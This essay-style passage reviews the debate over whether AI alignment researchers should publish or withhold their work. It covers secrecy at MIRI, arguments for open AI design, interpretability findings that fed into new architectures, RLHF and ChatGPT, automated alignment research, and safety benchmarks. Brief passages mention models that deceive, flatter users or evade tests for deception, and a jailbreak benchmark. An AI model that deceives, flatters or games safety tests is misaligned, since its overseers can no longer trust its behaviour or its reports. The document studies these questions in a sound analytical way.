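In the author's view, keeping unfinished reasoning private by default slows AI down only slightly and makes alignment research worse. Researchers learn less from each other, and their findings do not reach the people who build the most advanced systems. They may also avoid the most promising topics, because those are likely to bear on capabilities too.

Soares had made much the same complaint about researchers who allow themselves only safe ideas. He proposed letting them think in private. The 2023 author wanted them to stop worrying about whether their work would speed up AI and ask only how to reduce the risk. One commenter objected that the two questions are connected, since an earlier AGI leaves less time for safety research. The author also didn't estimate how much withdrawal had slowed AI, so readers could not tell whether the delay justified the withdrawal.

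The post quotes someone with apparent inside knowledge of MIRI, who thought "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). According to this person, MIRI believed that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities, and that discussing their work with other alignment researchers might spread it to those researchers and then to OpenAI. The person thought MIRI had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. This fear is much harder to limit than one about a particular theorem, because almost any serious conversation could pass on a way of thinking.

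The same commenter defended withholding some ideas case by case. If an idea is important and AI builders are bound to discover it anyway, a safety researcher can think about it privately until somebody else publishes it, and only then discuss the alignment work that depends on it. The commenter found these decisions stressful and never knew whether they were right, but still preferred them to a blanket policy.

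The post suggests that people making such decisions may fear doing harm more than they value doing good, and so take an uncertain harm more seriously than an equally uncertain benefit. That may be true of many researchers, but it doesn't show which papers would do harm. The commenter's approach also delays other alignment researchers who need the idea, because they cannot start work on it until the AI builders have found it too.

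## The case for publishing openly

When researchers keep unfinished reasoning private, they decide what everyone else may know. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the public should not have to trust them. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he argued that anyone should be able to study the design of a superhuman AI. Others have defended openness on different grounds, and some of their arguments support publishing finished safety methods but not unfinished reasoning.

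### Who answers for the design

Hibbard noted that managers make decisions for shareholders and officials make them for citizens, but both may serve their own interests instead. People guard against this by insisting on seeing what was decided and why. Hibbard wanted the designs of superhuman AI to be open for the same reason. He argued that those who design and pay for it will be acting for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and will face an intense temptation to cheat. He also expected openness to set a cooperative tone in politics, because the public could see that experts it trusted had a part in the decision.

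Hibbard thought nuclear weapons were a poor precedent for keeping AI designs secret, although secrecy has arguably served humanity well with the weapons themselves. A government that uses nuclear weapons destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, so it has reasons to hold back, whereas a small group that used an AI selfishly would gain power without losing wealth.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander worried more about a careless builder than a selfish one. He wrote that he would be delighted to learn that a villain had usable control of the first superintelligence, because he doubted that anyone would have such control. He preferred to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and Dr. Amoral, who isn't concerned about it. Publishing a design openly helps Dr. Amoral keep up with Dr. Good.

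In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard replied that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than most institutions have, and would have to interact with the world to learn. He argued that governments could therefore detect a secret project and stop it if the public demanded it. He also asked, fairly, how anybody would know that Dr. Good was good. But his plan works better against secret projects than careless ones, because Dr. Amoral may work openly, and a government that does not see the danger has no reason to stop him.

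The public may also be able to hold a project to account without seeing its algorithms. Hibbard's example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to misrepresent what its emissions software did. An inspector sworn to confidentiality could have read the software and exposed the lie. Hibbard did not trust regulators to work alone because he thought AI was so complicated that companies could easily influence them. His political argument is therefore strongest where inspectors are weak, and it applies more to a system someone intends to build than to a researcher's notes.

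### Errors that insiders miss

Yudkowsky hoped for a design that people could prove would stay friendly. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. He thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in a design. Even a proof would need the same scrutiny, because proposed proofs often contain errors and the real design might not meet the proof's conditions.

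Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues later argued that no company or government laboratory can match the range of people who work on a large open-source project such as Linux. Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute, also argued on his blog (The Multiverse According to Ben, 2016) that commercial goals lead a team to overlook certain risks, even if the goals are harmless in themselves.

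Outsiders can improve an AI's abilities as well as its safety, but Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) suggests that their criticism may help safety more. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do, but much less about whether it is safe. A team that wrongly believes its program plays Go well will find out in an afternoon, but one that wrongly believes its AI will stay obedient after becoming far more capable may have no test that could correct the mistake.

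Bostrom added that outsiders may care more about safety than insiders do, because safety benefits everyone while a better product benefits the company. Openness could reduce the focus on safety in an unusually altruistic group, since it would let in less conscientious people. But he warned that most groups probably consider themselves unusually altruistic.

A researcher can get some of this criticism without publishing. If each reviewer has an even chance of spotting a particular flaw, three reviewers working independently will find it 87.5% of the time, and ten will almost always find it. But three friends who learned the subject from each other are likely to miss the same flaw. The case for publishing depends on strangers seeing flaws that the friends miss, and on strangers reading the work at all, which they are more likely to do if it is a clear paper than if it is rough notes.

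### Reaching whoever builds the AI

A safety method protects people only if the builders of a dangerous AI know about it, and nobody can be sure who those builders will be. In January 2025, participants in an online discussion considered whether to publish a solution to corrigibility, the problem of making an AI accept correction and shutdown. One argued that a company without a solution would build AGI anyway, so researchers should publish every solution they find.

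The person who raised the question worried that a corrigible AI would obey whoever controlled it, including a tyrant. Another participant compared current AI policy to people in a crowded room fighting over who gets to hold a bomb, and thought defusing the bomb was more important. One proposal was to show an apparent solution to a chosen group first. The researcher would publish it if the group found that it didn't work, and would still publish by default, after a reasonable delay, if it did.

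Private disclosure would reach the leading laboratories as well as publication would, but it would miss an AI builder nobody had thought of. Publication would reach that builder and every reckless one too. That risk is worth taking for a method that only makes an AI safer, but not for reasoning that has not yet produced a method.

For publishing to help, builders also have to use what they read. Yudkowsky's case for publishing in 2001 assumed that friendliness would add little to the work of building an AI. If a method adds a lot of work, a company may know about it and still leave it out.

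### Whether secrets hold

In *Is Secrecy Worth It?*, swansont reports that some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb argued that there was "no secret to be kept". Soviet physicists were just as able to discover the facts, so secrecy could at best delay them slightly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but spies had helped, so the test is better evidence that secrets leak than that rivals rediscover them.

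Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, expected the same of AI. Individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would acquire them by reading the work, buying it or hiring the researchers, and governments might seize it. These organisations would own the computers that ran the most powerful AIs. Secrecy would then keep the ideas from the public but not from the people Hibbard most wanted to restrain.

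*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a LessWrong post, takes the argument much further. It starts from the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and infers that the number of people who know something is stable only at none, one or everybody. It also assumes that nothing can be all that dangerous if everyone knows how it works. It concludes that anyone who learns of a dangerous idea somebody else already knows should broadcast it, after some process of disclosure to the government.

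Both premises are weak. The post concedes that a secret can last a long time even if it isn't permanent, and a few years may be all that safety researchers need. Even if everyone knows about a hazard, that knowledge doesn't protect them if they have no defence against it. A commenter wanted to separate hazards that people can mitigate from those they cannot, and pointed out that no individual is clever enough to tell which is which. The commenter favoured responsible disclosure over both silence and broadcasting.

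The chance of rediscovery can also mislead a whole field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accepted that publishing does less harm if the people who might misuse a result would have found it themselves. But they thought researchers should ignore the chance that another research group might soon publish it, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups each publish because the other nine might, they release something that all ten could have withheld.

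Withholding publication is sound advice for a field that can agree on a rule. But a safety researcher who follows it alone gives up the benefits of publication while a commercial laboratory publishes the same idea anyway.

### What long secrecy does to an organisation

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, thought secrecy gradually damages whoever practises it. Writing about military technology, Kantrowitz (1989) distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect for reasons of prestige, money or politics. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, whereas in a secret project the outcome depends on who has more influence.

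Scientists who cannot publish also have to earn rewards by pleasing their superiors. Some will discover that secrecy hides waste and helps them get ahead, and others will learn from their example. Kantrowitz thought this behaviour took time to spread, so a new organisation whose members still had the habits of open science could use secrecy well in an emergency, as American scientists did in the Second World War.

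His essay has few examples, and a critic in a later online discussion questioned whether the damage keeps growing. Some agencies and defence contractors have done secret work for decades without an obvious decline. Companies also routinely develop products in secret, but customers eventually find out whether those products work, whereas a safety theory may never face such a test.

The harms that MIRI expected from its 2018 policy, such as harder recruitment, begin almost at once. The harm Kantrowitz described would come later and be hard for insiders to notice. But MIRI announced in 2020 that its private research had largely failed, so secrecy had not stopped its leaders from admitting a large error. Even if Kantrowitz was right, his argument supports a time limit on secrecy more than a rule against it, because keeping a rough idea private for six months is very different from running a secret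 programme for thirty years.

Kantrowitz also used an example from cryptography to argue that openness works better. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, objected to open research by a few mathematicians because it might alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency expected those countries' secret programmes to miss what a few academics could find. But the example also supports secrecy, because if well-funded secret programmes can miss an idea until somebody publishes it, rediscovery is much less certain than the atomic scientists believed.

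### Openness about what

Most of these arguments treat openness as one thing, but Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory can reveal its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and can reveal more or less of each. He judged each kind of openness by its effect on the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

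Openness about science and source code speeds up AI development, but Bostrom expected small increases in openness to speed it up only modestly. He was more concerned that they would narrow the gap between competitors. That effect matters less if advanced AI is far off, because the information would probably have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and close later, as Nesov wanted, but people who support openness because it promises to share the benefits of AI could not rely on that promise. It may also be easier to open a closed project than to close an open one, which is a reason to start closed.

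OpenAI's founders had considered becoming less open later. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that if AI improved very fast and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe one. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built.

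Today's public debate is mainly about weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a worry that criminals will use open models for hacking or advice on weapons, and the reply that criminals will get such models anyway, so everyone else needs them for defence. Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta are among the companies that joined a recent open letter on the issue. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, asked a Canadian parliamentary committee whether people would want a model to be open-source if it could help discover drugs but might also help create a bioweapon, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Neither side's arguments apply easily to unfinished reasoning, which nobody can test before releasing it.

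Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Friendly AI researchers disagree about that condition. They should publish a safety technique if they can share it without revealing the science behind it. But this is often impossible if Muehlhauser was right that much of the work concerns how an AI is built.

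Safety researchers may also gain less than others when AI research as a whole becomes more open. Bostrom reasoned that safety researchers already share most of their work, so more openness mainly helps people working on capabilities. This described the field better before MIRI's 2018 policy, but advocates of openness still have reason to specify what they want to open.

Knowing what AI systems can do helps governments and the public prepare, and may lead people to invest in safety when it is most needed. The same knowledge could also help a government take over a leading project. Bostrom cited a simple model in which more information about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, even if nobody learns how to build anything from it. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

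Openness about goals and governance has fewer drawbacks. It helps projects whose aims appeal to many people, and a competitor who expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush. Bostrom suggested that developers could own shares in each other or formally promise to collaborate. Openness about data is similar to openness about code, except that it also raises privacy problems and many data sets are useful for only one application.

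### Safety when rivals are close

Bostrom imagined a team that has a working AI but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the team can finish that work and still be ahead. If open research has cut the lead to two months, the rival will overtake the team before the work is done, so the team can choose safety only by giving up its influence over what happens next.

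A safety method that makes an AI slower causes the same difficulty. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. A team with a large lead could accept the slowdown for a while and use the time to look for a faster method or get other developers to agree to restrictions. A team in a close race would lose to a developer who left the safety method out.

Openness also adds competitors, and a single careless one may be enough to cause harm. If each rival had a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another LessWrong post, objected that OpenAI was creating more close competitors to DeepMind by sharing its results, and that some of them might care less about safety.

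Bostrom used a simple model to show why openness helps small groups catch up. Suppose an AI requires *k* more ideas, and a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each one in a given time, and so a probability *p*^*k* of finding them all. If *p* is 0.1, a group of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea. The group is then about 6.5 times as likely as the individual to succeed when one idea is missing, and 276 times as likely when three are. If everyone shares their ideas until only one is missing, a small group has a much better chance of finishing first.

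Publishing openly could stop one company from monopolising AI, which was part of OpenAI's original reason for openness. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that no small group could dominate if everyone had AI. Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would keep them under control. The AIs might cooperate against people, and laboratories that share code may end up with the same flaw.

His argument supports publishing results that shorten the control work. If a researcher finds a way to cut that work from six months to one, a team with a two-month lead can finish it before rivals catch up. An insight that only shortens the control work therefore helps in a close race. An insight that also helps rivals catch up has to shorten the control work by more than it shortens the lead. If publication reduces the lead from eight months to four and the control work from six to five, the leader no longer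 has enough time to complete it.

### Attackers, defenders and careless builders

In February 2019, OpenAI said it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish. They reason that attackers would probably find the flaw anyway, and that defenders need to know about it.

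This works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software flaws with a case from 2003, when a researcher discovered how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand.

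Shevlane and Dafoe thought many AI harms were more like the locks. Criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. A program that detected artificial voices would have to monitor private calls, and attackers could train their own program to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

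One framework compares how much publication helps attackers and defenders. For each side, the effect depends on whether people would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good solution exists, how many more people would look for one, and how hard it would be to spread. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

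A training method that makes an AI accept correction and shutdown might also make it better at following long instructions. The concern is developers who want the second effect and neglect the first. A large laboratory might discover a small refinement of an existing method by itself, so publishing one would add little. If the method depended on a very rare insight, even the best laboratory would be unlikely to discover it alone but could use it once it was published. Releasing working code would extend the benefit to smaller companies that might be unable to build the method from a paper.

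Only a few companies train the most powerful AIs, so they could adopt the method as a defense without millions of people changing their habits, though they would have to accept any loss of speed or performance. Publication is much riskier if a developer can keep the improvement in instruction-following without also making the AI accept shutdown. If the two effects can't be separated, even a developer who cares only about sales gets a safer system.

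The fit is poor because attackers and defenders are usually different people, whereas one laboratory can be both the careless builder and the defender. Shevlane and Dafoe addressed unintended harm in an appendix, replacing attackers with people who are negligent or put other goals first. They suggested that researchers could delay publishing a dangerous technology until they had fixed it. That makes sense for a text generator that produces offensive language, because its makers can test it, but friendly AI researchers would have to fix a system that nobody has built.

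The framework also leaves out the loss of time for safety research, which was Gooen and Shovelain's main concern. Even a careful developer may rely on a published method with an undiscovered flaw, and so deploy an AI that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory.

However, a warning is more likely to deter a careless builder than an attacker. A criminal who learns that a technique is dangerous may find it more attractive, while an engineer who wants to cure diseases has good reason to avoid building something that could kill people. Publishing a clear account of how an AI design could fail may therefore do more good than similar publication in computer security, especially if it explains the danger without explaining how to make the design work.

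## What happened to alignment work that was published

The arguments for publishing and for withholding both depend on what readers will do with a paper. The many papers safety researchers have published since 2010 now provide some evidence of that. AI builders seem to have ignored the most abstract work, but they built an industry on one method for teaching machines what people prefer.

### Decision theory and logical induction

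As far as the public record shows, no leading AI system uses logical induction or any of the decision theories that came out of LessWrong.

Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016, works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. The traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices. The method sets prices so that no fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Before anyone has calculated the trillionth digit of pi, for instance, a share in "the digit is 7" should cost about ten cents. A computer could run the method in principle, but far too slowly to be useful.

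The decision theories concern problems such as how a program should act when it faces an exact copy of itself. One answer is that the program should choose as if deciding for both, since the copy will do the same. Today's leading systems learn from text and rewards rather than calculating their actions from a theory like this, and their makers rarely need to decide what an ideal agent would do.

Dai feared in 2012 that decision theory might be dangerous to develop in public. There has been no known use of these ideas in the fourteen years since, but that is only weak evidence against the fear. Probability theory took much longer to be used in machine learning, and a company that used one of these ideas would not have to disclose it.

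Nobody has used logical induction to make a leading system safer, so the papers have so far contributed little to either capabilities or safety.

### Interpretability and the Hungry Hungry Hippos

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, so their findings are about systems that companies build. One of these findings influenced a new design in December 2022.

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each word with the words before it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described parts of these networks, which they called induction heads, that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a story contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dalloway".

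Attention requires much more computation on long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by processing the text in order and keeping a running summary, so doubling the length only a little more than doubles the work. But a summary can lose details, and earlier models of this kind were poor at recalling a particular word.

"Hungry Hungry Hippos", the paper that introduced H3, addresses this weakness with a small test. The model reads pairs such as "a 4, b 7, c 1", then sees "b" and has to answer 7. The paper draws on Anthropic's account of induction heads to sketch how attention could solve the test, then adds components to a state space model so that it can do something similar. One component carries each item forward a step, so that the model can pair it with the item that follows. Another stores the pairs for later.

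*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 LessWrong post, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, also credited research on the inner workings of transformers. The post's author thought the two papers would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the best available, but still took the example as evidence that understanding a system helps people improve it.

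State space models have since done better than that forecast suggested. Mamba, a widely used design from 2023, builds on H3, and several companies have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Some of the largest laboratories do not disclose their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use anything similar. The induction heads paper was only one of the things H3's designers built on, though, and they might have found another way to pass their test.

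A commenter on the post thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. Other researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but as far as the commenter knew, none of those improvements had lasted as models grew. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks fail this way. The commenter added that one lasting improvement could have a very large effect, so a run of harmless cases is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

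Someone else replied that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment. The best example they knew of such an improvement was activation addition, in which researchers add a pattern to a network's internal activity to change its behavior. They noted that its inventors were trying to understand a model's values, whereas Anthropic had explored transformers in general. Since improving capabilities is easier and more people work on it, they expected general exploration to lead mostly to insights about capabilities, and they wanted researchers to concentrate on values.

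Another participant pointed out a gap in this argument. A goal may be easy because there are many ways to reach it, so finding one more adds little. But if alignment is hard because nobody has a workable approach, the first one would be extremely valuable. General exploration could then be worthwhile even if it produced ten capabilities insights for each alignment insight, provided the alignment insight was a real solution.

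### Whether to keep publishing interpretability

H3 also prompted two alignment researchers to propose criteria for publication in April 2023. They recommended weighing how easily a result advances alignment against how much it could advance capabilities. They thought basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. A technique for detecting whether a network represents some concept seemed safer to them, and one more example of a known mechanism seemed to carry very little risk. They wanted researchers with risky work to show it to a few trusted people first.

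They also warned against learning too much from experience. A few findings probably account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm still doesn't know whether publishing a major one would be safe. Publication could also do harm without improving capabilities. For example, a company might train its model until it passes a published test for deception, yet the model might still deceive people in other ways.

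Soares made a case for secrecy that depends on interpretability succeeding. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he supported the research, wanted the field to grow, and thought secrecy would hinder that growth. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected researchers to find such insights before they understood networks well enough to make a difference to safety, and he wanted them to be working privately by the time they did. They could still share findings with people at other organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it was much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

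One commenter replied that Soares pictured interpretability as a matter of a few big insights. The commenter expected it to consist largely of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then inspect their models fairly easily. That trade is reasonable if developers use the tools to find dangerous behaviour, but they may mainly use them to fix problems that hurt sales.

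Other defenders of publication argued from the track record of published work. One challenged critics to name one major advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and argued that such research had helped safety while doing almost nothing to advance capabilities. Someone offered Hyena, but this was a weak answer at the time because nobody knew whether it would work at scale.

The record does not show that Soares was wrong, however, because he was worried about what would happen if interpretability became much better. One researcher hoped to understand a Go-playing network well enough to write an equivalent program by hand, and expected this understanding to advance capabilities a great deal. By this account, interpretability has contributed little to capabilities because it has not yet explained much, which also limits its usefulness for alignment.

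The claim of almost no externalities looks weaker given the cases collected in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, two researchers developed a way to see which parts of an image a network responded to, and used it to design a better image classifier. Studies of image-processing transformers led to the addition of "register tokens", which improved the models. Researchers also studied how transformers represent word order, found the limits of the original method and replaced it with others that helped make very long inputs possible.

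The work on word order is the most important of these cases, because today's leading language models depend on long inputs. But Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, and much of the work he includes had nothing to do with alignment. Of his examples, induction heads are the clearest case of AI builders using a finding from researchers concerned about safety. The wider list shows that understanding networks often improves capabilities, as Soares expected.

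Potts was less impressed by interpretability's benefits for safety. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody traced the problem to a particular mechanism inside the network. Potts still expected interpretability to help safety in the long run, but had no example of it having done so.

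Researchers also disagree about which findings are correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, described two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A further study found that both were partly right but that their different methods prevented a proper comparison. Lan and colleagues argued that many findings remain underused in areas such as medical AI because nobody can certify that they are valid.

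Leading laboratories have continued to publish on interpretability. Staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined academics and others to write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a public survey of the field's unsolved problems. Potts wanted interpretability researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models, and to rely less on AI safety as a purpose. If they take this advice, capabilities gains will become a goal of the research rather than a side effect.

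### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

AI builders have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) far more than anything from interpretability research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published an influential version of it in 2017. They wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define.

In one example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A program called the reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If it gave one clip a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, it predicted a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, that the person would prefer the first. The robot then practised by trial and error to earn high scores. Teaching it took about 900 choices, which a person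 could make in less than an hour.

The same method works for language if people compare written answers. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. After training on people's preferences, it is much more likely to answer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred a model trained this way to GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year, it released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method.

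Training on human feedback probably did not teach these models much about the world, since they had already learned most of what they knew from text. It made that knowledge easy to use and therefore easy to sell, so even an AI company that didn't care about safety would have wanted this training.

Christiano defended the research in early 2023. He saw human feedback as one of the simplest plausible approaches to alignment, and thought researchers needed to try it before they could study harder problems properly. He also thought companies would soon have made their models useful without it, for example by training them to imitate good answers. In his view, if safety researchers had held the method back, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then been surprised by a faster jump.

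His critics answered that ChatGPT had set off a race. It attracted enormous investment and pushed Google and others to release competing products sooner. They thought this acceleration of AI development far outweighed anything safety researchers learned from the method.

Both sides' arguments depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. If a company could have made an equally popular chatbot by imitation a year later, the method brought the race forward by at most about a year. Some of ChatGPT's success also came from being free and simple to use. But even a few months matter if safety researchers needed them. The critics were also right that the money was a bigger effect than the technique, which a technical comparison of the method with its alternatives would have missed.

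Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already objected to treating user preferences as a safety goal. Users prefer smarter models, they argued, so training a model to satisfy users over many tasks may simply make it more capable. They suggested modelling more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead. This would add less to a model's general capabilities, but it would also do less to make the model follow instructions, which is part of what alignment means today.

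Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Their earlier experience with human feedback probably made this easier, although they had strong commercial reasons to try it anyway.

### Automated alignment research

By 2026, researchers were publishing AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI systems proposed training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure in a language model, including deception and sycophancy. The systems had to improve the model's scores on several standard safety tests while largely preserving its general abilities.

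The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the systems had not optimized for, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated systems human ideas to start from did not improve the results. The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because the people had to propose a method in one go and a human project would normally take much longer than a day. It still suggests that AI can do some useful alignment research cheaply.

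The same kind of system could probably speed up capabilities research. It proposes a change to training, measures the result and uses the score to choose what to try next. A developer could make general ability the target, rather than something to preserve as in the published study, by replacing the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics. Much of the rest could stay unchanged.

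Publishing the study may not have added much to this risk, because AI companies already use their models for research. A company able to run such a system hardly needs a safety paper to give it the idea. The training methods that the system discovered are a separate matter, since a way to make a model less deceptive could be useful to every developer but give little help to one who only wants a more powerful model.

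The greater concern is that automation may help capabilities more than alignment even if everyone publishes everything. Automation works best when a computer can score the result, which is often possible in programming and mathematics. The study chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the remaining work consists of vague tasks whose results people find hard to check. Even without trying to sabotage this work, AI systems could produce convincing research with a serious error that neither they nor people notice. The developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe.

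### Measuring capabilities externalities

Arguments about all these cases would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how much a safety method helps capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measuring a method's effect on both a safety goal and general abilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. They wanted researchers to improve safety relative to general abilities, preferably without improving general abilities at all.

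Suppose an image classifier is 75% accurate and detects 60% of the unusual images it should flag. A method that raises detection to 80% and leaves accuracy at 75% has improved safety specifically. A method that raises both figures to 80% may only have produced a better classifier, which would detect more unusual images anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika showed that real classifiers tend to improve at both together, but some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

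They also designed a questionnaire for safety papers. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an interpretability paper, includes a completed one, which notes that the work might hasten general capabilities or catastrophe if people worry less about deceptive AI and so race harder to build AI. That is a thoughtful answer that no benchmark would have revealed. But the people who fill in the questionnaire also want to publish the paper, which could bias their answers.

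Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied the benchmarks themselves because they feared that companies could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models.

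They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
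|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
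| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with models' capabilities. The figure for MT-Bench supports the earlier complaint about user preferences. Some models with no chatbot training also scored higher on it than many that had been trained as chatbots. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more inclined to flatter, so knowing what is right did not make them act on it.

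How researchers score calibration can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Take one model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 50% confident and right half the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and Brier scores, but only 20.1% between accuracy and calibration error alone.

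A high figure in these correlations means that better models tend to score well on the benchmark. It doesn't show that a method for raising the score makes a model better at anything else, so the correlations don't measure how much safety research improves capabilities, although people sometimes treat them as if they did. People usually conclude from a high figure that the problem may shrink by itself as models improve, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. The study left out interpretability because that field had no established benchmarks.

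Hendrycks and Mazeika's test comes closer to measuring leakage because it is applied to one method at a time, but it doesn't measure influence on later researchers. The discovery of induction heads would have passed easily, since it explained how existing models worked without raising benchmark scores, yet it later helped inspire H3.

Newer studies cast doubt on the benchmarks as well. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used bias test agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias test, so a new model can appear less biased because it reasons better.

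Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. In one test, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time. It also catches every unsafe record, and it scores 0.69 out of 1 on the test's official scale, which combines those two figures. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

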